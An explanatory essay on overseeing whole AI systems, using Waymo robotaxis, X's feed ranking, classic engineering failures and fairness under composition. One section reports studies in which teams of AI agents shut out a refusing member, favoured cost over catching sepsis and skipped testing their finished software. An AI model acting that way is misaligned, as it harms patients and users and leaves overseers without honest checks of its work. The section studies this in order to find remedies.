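# Why complete AI systems such as self-driving cars and social media platforms need oversight beyond testing of individual components

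## The parts of a self-driving taxi service and a social media platform

A self-driving taxi service, or robotaxi service, carries passengers in cars that have no human driver. A social media platform hosts what its users post and selects which posts each user sees. Both rely on machine-learned models, which are programs that get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers test these models one at a time, but the complete systems also need oversight beyond the testing of individual components.

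Harm often comes from the way components work together, which a test of one component cannot reveal. A pedestrian detector, a braking system and a remote helper can each do what their designers intended and still contribute to a crash, if those designers made false assumptions about the other components or the street. Somebody therefore has to examine the complete service, and keep examining it as its software, suppliers and surroundings change. Companies do much of this work themselves, but they also profit from the service, which is the main reason to give part of the job to outsiders. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), named after a common score for a model's accuracy, argues that good scores on component tests are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety on their own.

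A component is any software, hardware or team that people can specify and test separately, such as a pedestrian detector, a ranking model or a remote-assistance desk. The whole system includes all the components, the people who run and use them, and the surroundings in which they work.

### Inside a robotaxi service

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). The current generation of its technology has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and external microphones (Waymo, 2024). The sensors compensate for one another's limits. Lidar measures distances with laser light to capture shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous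 Miles*, 2026). The microphones often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo, 2026).

Perception software turns these signals into a description of the scene, which might include a cyclist, a parked van and a red light. Prediction software estimates where everything that moves will go next. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts them into steering and braking. The typical architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate vision components in perception alone.

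Waymo has moved away from that layout. Its engineers found that a collection of specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for tracking cars, became impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one large model handles perception and prediction and proposes paths. A slower part of the same model, trained on images and text, handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Separate software in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

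After this merger, there may no longer be a separate pedestrian detector to test. Waymo has kept some intermediate outputs, such as lists of objects, that engineers can inspect. But Kroll and colleagues warn that a single big model only seems to reduce the interactions between functions, because those interactions now happen inside one component.

The driving software also uses a detailed stored map, which Waymo treats as one more input and which helps when visibility is poor. A carmaker supplies the base vehicle, including the brakes, steering, doors and battery. Waymo fits the same driving system to more than one model, including the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

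People are also part of the service. When the driving software cannot settle a situation, it sends a request to a remote-assistance agent, who gives advice but does not steer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The software can reject the advice, though a Waymo car once passed a stopped school bus after following an agent's wrong answer. By contrast, Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. None of the seven would tell the senator how often its staff step in.

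Hubbard (2026) counted 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides. The count, in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data that Waymo must give the state.

Fleet operations are easy to overlook because passengers rarely see them. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service, Waymo (2026) describes rider-support staff, depots, incident managers on duty around the clock, and the manual retrieval of cars that cannot continue. The service also has to decide where empty cars should go, which is a large job because 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in that quarter had no rider aboard.

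A self-driving taxi service also depends on conditions in the street. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases the software first requests confirmation from a remote agent and the car waits for the reply. A power outage can therefore create a workload problem for the remote agents, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Police and fire crews also have to deal with the cars. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message.

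In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) suggests that the analysis should include the conditions behind accidents that designers have some control over. Waymo, for example, cannot prevent a power outage, but it can decide how many people will be available to answer requests during one. Dobbe looks to institutions, including regulators, to address conditions that no designer controls.

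### Inside a social media platform

The central component of a platform is its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. X, formerly Twitter, makes a convenient example because its sister company xAI has published code for the "For You" feed. As xAI's *X algorithm* explains, the software collects candidate posts from accounts that the user follows and from the platform at large. For every candidate, a model predicts the probability that this user will take each of several actions, and the software adds the probabilities up with weights:

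score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Some weights are negative, so a post that the user will probably dislike drops down the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A pleasant post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A provocative one with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks higher. Engineers can check the probabilities against what users later did, but no accuracy test can show whether the weights are right, because they express what the company wants from its feed.

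Alongside the recommender, the platform runs content classifiers, models that label posts as spam, nudity, violence and so on, so that it can remove them or limit their reach. Advertising software places paid posts in the same feed and uses signals about neighbouring posts to keep ads away from sensitive material. Notifications bring people back after they have closed the app. Age checks estimate or verify how old a user is, and other components depend on the result. If a check misclassifies a child as an adult, every protection that relies on age fails for that child, even if the protections themselves are working correctly.

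User controls include screen-time limits, parental settings and buttons for hiding a post. Their effect depends on whether people use them. In its preliminary findings on TikTok, the European Commission considered the parental controls too complex and the screen-time tools easy to ignore, according to a summary in Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act*. TikTok calls the assessment completely false. The case is useful here because the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) treats infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system as one design.

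Creators and users are part of the whole system because they react to it. After X's code came out, a developer published *x-algo*, a toolkit that analyzes the ranking code, identifies 19 predicted actions in it and helps people score and rewrite their posts to reach more people. The posts the recommender ranks next month will therefore differ from those engineers tested it on, partly because of how it ranked posts this month.

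### Reliable is not the same as safe

An accident is an unplanned or undesired event that causes harm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A car that travels fast while its software fails to recognise pedestrians is in a hazardous state even if the street is empty. So is a platform on which a twelve-year-old's account has an adult's settings. "Accident" fits the platform less well, since lost sleep can build up over months without any single identifiable event. Safety engineers also use the broader word "loss", which covers both cases. They concentrate on hazards because a designer can often prevent a hazardous state but cannot control whether a child steps into the road.

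Reliability means a component or system performs as specified, and engineers often express it as the average time between failures. Safety means the risk of accidents is acceptably low. A system can have either one without the other.

Imagine a car with the rule "drive at the speed limit stored in the map". The city opens a school and cuts the limit on that street from 40 to 20 miles per hour, but nobody updates the map. The car follows its rule on every trip without failing, but it is dangerous. Now imagine a car with an oversensitive fault monitor. Several times a day, it pulls into the nearest parking space and waits for a technician. This car fails constantly and infuriates its passengers, but it hardly ever hurts anyone.

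Real services partly show the second pattern. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor. Hubbard's count of remote-assistance stops is about 800 times as large, so nearly all the stops must have ended without a collision. It is harder to tell whether they were harmless, because the total does not show where the cars stood, and a stopped car that is a nuisance in a parking space is a hazard in front of a fire station.

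The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how parts interact and can't be determined from any single part. Dobbe quotes her statement that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems with machine-learned parts, uses her example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve improves safety more, even on a tank with thin walls.

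### Levels of testing

Engineers test at several levels, from a single component up to the running service.

| Level | Question | Robotaxi example | Platform example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Does this component meet its specification? | Run a pedestrian detector on labelled images that it has not seen | Compare predicted likes with actual likes |
| Integration | Do connected components pass on the right information in time? | Check that a detected pedestrian reaches the planner soon enough to brake | Check that the result of an age check reaches the feed and the advertising software |
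| Whole system | Is the service acceptably safe in the conditions its designers foresaw? | Simulation, closed track, then public roads with a specialist aboard | Trial of a new feed on a sample of users |
| In service | Does it stay safe in conditions nobody foresaw? | Reports of collisions, stops and hard braking | Complaints, surveys and outside research |

Simulation can mislead if it only replays recorded traffic, because the surrounding cars do what they did on the day of the recording, whatever the tested car does. Waymo therefore uses "closed-loop" simulation, in which a simulated driver reacts when the robotaxi swerves or brakes. Road trials follow. In July 2026, Waymo was running IONIQ 5 cars autonomously with a specialist aboard, to validate the system on that vehicle before removing the specialist (Waymo, 2026). California requires a similar sequence. Companies must test with a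 safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially, and light vehicles must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase.

Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so its fleet there covers the 50,000 miles of a test phase in a little over three hours. If a problem strikes at random once every 100,000 miles on average, there is about a 61% chance that it never appears during the test phase, yet the California fleet would run into it three or four times a day. Oversight at the in-service level is therefore essential, and it matters what companies have to report. The CPUC used to collect counts of collisions and citations but no details about cars that stood still when they should have been moving. It now has a category for stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo has objected that nobody can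 be certain the help was needed without an expert review of each stop.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that engineers built something to its specification, while validation means checking that the specification was right for the purpose. The car outside the new school passes verification every time because it drives at exactly the speed in the map. It fails validation, which someone would discover only by comparing the map with the street. Similarly, a platform can verify that its model predicts replies accurately without knowing whether replies are a good basis for choosing what a thirteen-year-old sees at midnight.

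A conventional component has a written specification, but the National Academies point out that a learned component is specified by its training examples, since nobody can write down what a car looks like in terms of pixels. If the examples contain no overturned lorries, the specification has a gap, and a test set drawn from the same collection will have the same gap. They propose that a separate test team draw up its own data requirements and collect its own data.

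Kroll and colleagues argue that verification and validation compare components with specifications under assumed conditions, and that neither generally captures how a complex system behaves in real use. This criticism fits validation that stops at a list of simulated scenarios. It applies less to validation of the complete service on real streets with real staff, but even then some assumptions cannot be tested in advance. For example, a robotaxi needs software that recognises when it has met an unfamiliar kind of object. Engineers estimate how well such software works by holding back some known objects during training and presenting them later as if they were new. The estimate holds only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the robotaxi will meet, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can test this before the system is in service.

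## Why parts that pass their tests can form an unsafe system

Suppose a machine works only if all 100 of its components work, and each one works 99.9% of the times it is used. If the failures are independent, the machine works 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, of the time, so it fails almost one time in ten. If each component works 99.99% of the time instead, the machine works 99% of the time. But this calculation covers only components that fail on their own. The 100 components also form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, and testing each component alone doesn't show how any pair interacts. Many of those pairs don't interact, though it can take careful study to find out which, and some accidents happen only when three or four components interact.

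### Correct parts that interact badly

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because of how its landing legs and software interacted. Each of the three legs had a sensor that signalled contact with the ground, so that the software could shut off the descent engines at once. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could make a sensor send a brief false signal. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software would have recorded the false signal as a touchdown. When it began to act on the sensor readings at 40 metres, it would have cut the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

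A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory called this the most probable cause, but it could not be certain because the lander sent no data during its descent. If the board was right, no component failed. The sensors behaved as such sensors normally do, and the software met its written requirements.

### A part reused in changed surroundings

A component can also become dangerous without changing. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's movements, had come almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The system's software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that limit, and engineers had left the conversion unprotected to save computing time. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times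 as fast, so the number overflowed. The unit shut down and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The program had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that nobody had tested the unit with the new rocket's trajectory. Years of successful flights were good evidence that the unit worked on Ariane 4, but little evidence that it would work on a faster rocket.

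Kroll and colleagues describe a similar argument at Boeing, which told regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways on the airliner, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. A robotaxi company that moves a pedestrian detector from a desert city to a snowy one also has to ask whether the detector's past performance is enough evidence.

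### Backups that fail together

Ariane 5 carried a second inertial unit as a backup. It ran the same program and had shut down for the same reason, less than a tenth of a second before the main unit.

Two backups that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses, provided their failures are independent. Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as a software error, a flood or a power cut. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If p is the probability that one backup fails, then:

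P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

The pair now fails about once in 19,600 uses, or 51 times as often as the independent pair. Shared causes account for 98% of the double failures.

Making each backup more reliable therefore helps less than it would if the backups failed independently. If both become ten times as reliable and β stays at 5%, double failures become only ten times rarer instead of a hundred times rarer. It may be better to remove shared causes of failure. Reducing β from 5% to 1% makes double failures nearly five times rarer even if neither backup improves.

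Backups are less likely to fail together if they have different designs. A robotaxi has cameras, lidar and radar partly because fog and darkness affect them differently. This kind of diversity is harder to achieve in software. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers work separately from the same specification, then ran every program on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, in part because different people had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

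Learned components may share weaknesses if their training data overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating such components as untrusted black boxes and checking their outputs with separate software. They prefer conventional software that engineers fully understand, but concede that perception is difficult to check without AI. If the checker does use AI, it should at least differ from the component it checks.

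### Feedback loops

Some components change the data that engineers later use to judge them. Dobbe's example is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur and police decide where to patrol.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records show 60 offences in one and 40 in the other because police used to patrol the first district more. The model learns from these records, and commanders send 60% of patrols to the first district. Officers mostly record the crime they encounter, so next month's records again show about 60 and 40. The forecast matches the records every month but is wrong about how much crime each district has. If commanders concentrate patrols even more, the gap in the records will grow.

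This model would pass an accuracy test, because the test data come from the same loop. Technical checks for bias in its outputs do not remove the problem, because police officers' decisions are part of the loop. Social media feeds contain similar loops. Driving does too, on a much shorter timescale, because every steering command changes what the cameras record next.

### Component scores that do not predict driving

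Researchers often test driving models "open-loop". They show the model a moment from a recorded human drive, score its plan for the next few seconds, and then show it the next recorded moment, regardless of what it planned. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and the model has to continue from wherever the car ends up. Open-loop tests are much quicker and easier to repeat, so they would be a convenient substitute if they predicted closed-loop performance.

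Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found the opposite on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measured how closely a plan followed the human driver, and the closed-loop score covered collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules. These are their results for three planners, out of 100:

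| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, a simple set of rules more than 20 years old | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Open, a small neural network that ignores other vehicles | 86 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 42 | 93 |

PDM-Open receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent movements. Although it cannot detect traffic, it beat every other planner in the open-loop comparison, which scores planned paths against a human driver's recorded path. In closed loop, where the planner controls the car, its small errors could accumulate until the car left the road. The older rule-based planner lost open-loop points for choices that may be safe, such as taking a different lane from the human driver.

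*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the developers of nuPlan, warns that rule-based planners may have an unfair advantage when the simulated traffic follows similar rules. This advantage cannot explain the closed-loop scores in the table, because the other vehicles in those tests repeated their recorded movements.

Newer open-loop scores are better at predicting closed-loop results. NAVSIM, now the main open-loop benchmark, checks whether a plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in the same order. They found no significant correlation for the older measure, distance from the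 human path, across seven models.

Eight models is a small sample, and their rankings on the two tests were not identical. SafeDrive had the best collision score but dropped from third place overall on NAVSIM to fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. The drop is therefore poor evidence that SafeDrive is unsafe, although a car that hesitates too long can also cause problems.

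A model with a good NAVSIM score can also fail often at a basic task such as turning at a junction. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 269 junction turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. For the four models that had NAVSIM scores, 86–95% of their plans for turns in NAVSIM succeeded. In closed loop, the same four passed only 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. All six models averaged 36%, while replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

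Most failures did not involve other traffic. The car left the road, missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. To find out why, Gao and colleagues rotated a car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, and three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. When they corrected the angle of the plans on 71 failed turns, usually by less than 2 degrees, the cars completed 36 of them. With the same corrections in random directions, the cars completed only 3.

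NAVSIM misses this weakness because its test positions lie on or near a human driver's path. When Gao and colleagues placed one model at the human's positions, it planned badly on only 2–3% of frames inside junctions, compared with 12% when it drove on from positions it had reached itself. A second explanation, from *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), is that models that learn by imitating recordings get no feedback about the long-term results of their actions.

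These results concern research models, and robotaxis routinely complete ordinary turns. Waymo's research is more favourable to open-loop testing. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), its engineers trained models of increasing size and found that closed-loop failures fell steadily as open-loop scores improved. They concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. The findings are compatible, because Waymo compared larger and smaller versions of one design while the other studies compared different designs. Open-loop scores may therefore be enough for a company to see that its new model is better than its old one, but not for a regulator to judge which of two companies has the safer car.

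Closed-loop performance also depends on how components fit together. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) combined several programs that predict the movements of other road users with two planners, and tested the combinations on 50 difficult scenes. One predictor was perfect because it looked up what the other road users had done in the recording. With this predictor, the car still caused collisions in 12% of scenes when the planner considered only the most likely future, compared with 2% when the planner prepared for several possible futures.

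With that more careful planner, collisions occurred in 8% of scenes using a learned predictor and in 2% using a version with 86% fewer parameters and slightly worse accuracy scores. That is four collisions versus one in 50 scenes, so the ranking of the two predictors could easily be luck. The result for perfect predictions is more important, because no improvement to the predictor could have removed the collisions that remained.

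Closed-loop simulators have weaknesses too. Among the models that Gao and colleagues tested, those whose developers had used one of the simulators passed 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the others. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner without cameras scored 32.2% on one closed-loop benchmark, while a similar planner with cameras scored 36.4%, so the benchmark cannot contain much that requires sight. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends using at least one benchmark based on real recordings together with one in which the traffic reacts.

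### Fair components in an unfair system

Safety is not the only property that can disappear when components combine. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved a similar result for fairness. They use a definition in which people who are similar for the purposes of a task must have similar chances of being selected. For two people u and v with selection probabilities p(u) and p(v), the requirement is:

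|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

D measures how different the two people are for that task. If they are equally qualified for a job, D is 0 and their chances of seeing the job advertisement must be equal.

Consider an invented case in which Ana and Ben are equally qualified. An employer bids to show each of them a job advertisement with a probability of 80%, which is fair. A shop that sells household goods bids for Ana with a probability of 70% and for Ben with 20%. That is also fair by this definition if Ana, who has just had a baby, is much more likely to buy. The page has one advertising slot, and the shop pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Ana sees the job advertisement only if the shop does not bid:

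Ana: (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 24%

Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 64%

Neither advertiser treated Ana unfairly, but she is far less likely to learn about the job. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks in which people's differences matter, some pair of fair classifiers will produce an unfair result, whatever rule the platform uses to settle competing bids. Not every combination is unfair, but they cite field research in which advertisements intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because advertisers competed more for the attention of some groups.

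The employer might notice that too few women see the job ad, and respond by bidding more to reach all women. As many women as men could then see the ad, but it could still miss mothers because the shop outbids everyone for them. The employer may have no data on who is a parent, and may not be allowed to collect it.

Fairness can also be lost when several decisions serve the same purpose. Suppose two colleges, deciding independently, each give one student a 30% chance of admission and a slightly better student a 40% chance. Suppose also that their abilities justify this 10-point difference. The first student has a 51% chance of getting into at least one college and the second has a 64% chance, so the gap has grown to 13 points. If each college had given them chances of 60% and 70%, the gap would have shrunk to 7 points.

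Dwork and Ilvento also found combinations that preserve fairness. In the advertising case, the platform can choose one advertiser at random and let only that one bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Ben both have a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. However, the share of empty slots rises from 6% to 25% for Ana and from 16% to 50% for Ben. The platform can do this without changing either advertiser's classifier, but somebody has to be responsible for the combination.

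### Teams of AI agents

Language models now often work in teams, so researchers can compare one model with several copies of itself. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams. On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics, partly because single agents more often refused dubious work. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on without it. But about 78% of the difference in ethics scores remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

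*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the software on 100 others. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

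The researchers compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager that divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. They repeated each condition about 30 times for each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two.

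More capable models do not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, and the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12–17 points for the other models. An operator therefore could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's results or from the team's behaviour on another task.

The main explanation in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, as each programmer worked on only one module. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. They explained much less in the recommender task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

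The researchers found that neither a group chat nor peer review worked reliably, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Nor did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams close to the single agent's results in nearly every case.

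The experiment is limited because all the models came from one company, another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour, and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that it is often sensible for agents to stay within their assigned tasks, because exceeding their instructions can cause harm too. The manager had divided all the work on the modules, but nobody had the job of checking that the complete program was safe.

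### Perrow and Leveson

Two theories of accidents focus on interactions but reach different conclusions about what engineers can do. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are complex if components affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. Coupling is tight if problems spread quickly and there is little slack for recovery. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to the others.

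A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, even if rare, and therefore called them "normal". Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions. Managers also face a dilemma, because complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

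Leveson regards safety as a problem of control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers, from software and operators up to managers and regulators. Each level enforces constraints on the level below, such as "the engines must stay on until the lander is on the ground", and needs feedback about whether those constraints hold. Accidents happen when a necessary constraint is missing or nobody enforces it effectively.

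As Dobbe explains, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to influence the process, a way to observe it and a model of how it works. Many accidents occur because the model does not match reality. For example, the software on the Mars Polar Lander had already recorded a touchdown when the lander was still 40 metres up. Analysts use STPA, a method built on STAMP, to look for errors like this in advance.

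Perrow and Leveson disagree about whether an accident requires a failure. Perrow defined system accidents as unexpected interactions of multiple failures, while Leveson's theory allows for accidents in which nothing fails. Her theory better fits the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. They also disagree about whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable. In a 2009 article, Leveson and three colleagues accepted that redundancy has serious limits in complex systems, but argued that Perrow had neglected other ways to make systems safe, such as eliminating a hazard, simplifying the interactions or loosening the coupling.

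Past disasters give Leveson some support. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that catastrophes such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger came from inherently unforeseeable interactions. People knew about the risks beforehand, but their organisations did not act. Perrow could reply that organisations fail in this way so regularly that it makes little practical difference whether the risks were foreseeable.

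Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow expects accidents to be rare, so a plant can run for decades without contradicting him. Leveson's theory is hard to refute because, after any accident, an analyst can think of a constraint that would have prevented it. Her approach is more useful to a designer, since it turns a general worry into specific requirements. Perrow's warning applies most where designers cannot list the interactions. Bloomfield and Rushby fear that this will be true of AI systems that become deeply embedded in society, because the real boundary of such a system may be wider than anyone anticipated.

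### Can proofs about parts add up?

Some engineers would say that these cases call for better specifications of the components. They can point to assume-guarantee reasoning, in which every component has a contract. The contract states what the component guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. In the simplest case, the proof has three steps:

1. Component 1 guarantees A.
2. Component 2 guarantees G whenever A holds.
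3. Components 1 and 2 together guarantee G.

If two components rely on each other, an argument that both keep their guarantees could become circular. Engineers can avoid this by showing that each component keeps its guarantee at the next moment if the other has kept its guarantee up to now.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second. Its detector is guaranteed to report any pedestrian within 30 metres, and its computer is guaranteed to apply the brakes within half a second. The brakes are guaranteed to slow the car at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road. The car travels at most 5 metres before braking and then needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so it stops within 15 metres, well short of a stationary pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Engineers can work this out from the guarantees without testing every combination of detector, computer and brakes.

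This objection is serious because the method does turn proofs about parts into a proof about the whole. It works best when engineers can define every connection and control or measure the surroundings, as with computer chips and communication protocols. It can also catch errors in reused components. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that the Ariane 5 failure showed the need for contracts. If the unit's stated requirements had included the limit on the horizontal velocity number, they argued, the new rocket's engineers would have known to check it.

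But a contract covers only the assumptions that somebody writes down. The engineers on the Mars Polar Lander knew about the false signals, but a contract would have helped only if one of them had realised that the signals mattered to the software. The calculation for the car also omits several conditions. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second squared, and it would need 55 metres to stop. A pedestrian might step out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, where no detector could have picked them up earlier. In both cases the proof is still valid, but its assumptions don't hold on that street.

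A further difficulty is that learned components have training examples instead of a written specification. Engineers can estimate how often a learned detector will report a pedestrian within 30 metres, but they cannot guarantee that it always will. The problem is greater for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot state assumptions about surroundings that customers have yet to choose. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, stresses how many uses and settings such a model may have.

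Contracts are still worth writing for these systems because engineers can use them to decide what to monitor. A car can estimate how slippery the road is and slow down before its braking assumption fails. Separate software can check some outputs of a learned planner, as it does in Waymo's cars. The proof then depends less on the planner and more on the checker, but it still depends on accurate information about the street. A monitor can also detect only the conditions its designers thought to include.

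## Two Waymo failures traced through the whole service

Waymo's designers had thought of dark traffic lights and stopped school buses. But a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many of its cars stopped in the road, and in Austin, Texas, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but crash statistics leave out incidents without a collision, such as an empty car blocking an ambulance or a car illegally passing a school bus.

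### How a car gets help

About 70 remote-assistance agents, some of them in the Philippines, answer requests from Waymo cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Because one pool of agents serves every city, a surge of requests in one city could also lengthen the wait in others.

Police officers and firefighters who find a Waymo car in their way have a separate way to get it moved. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, describes the usual steps. Firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they contact the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they can release it for a firefighter to drive away. First responders can also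 call a telephone hotline.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights had gone dark by noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back to their depots because its buildings had also lost power.

At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights rose far above their usual level and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

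Waymo later told the CPUC that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and fell into the state's category of stops needing outside help. Some press accounts, including KQED's, misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved the car in the remaining cases, which a spokesperson said happened 62 times.

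The 96% figure shows how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a street for 40 minutes before driving on counts as a success, just like one that waited two minutes. San Francisco could not calculate the durations itself because Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential.

Waymo also cautioned that dark signals did not cause all of the 1,593 stops. Some may have resulted from heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or an ordinary wait behind a stationary vehicle. In a blog post of 23 December, the company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each long stop. An engineer who assessed the cars one intersection at a time might have judged their performance fairly good.

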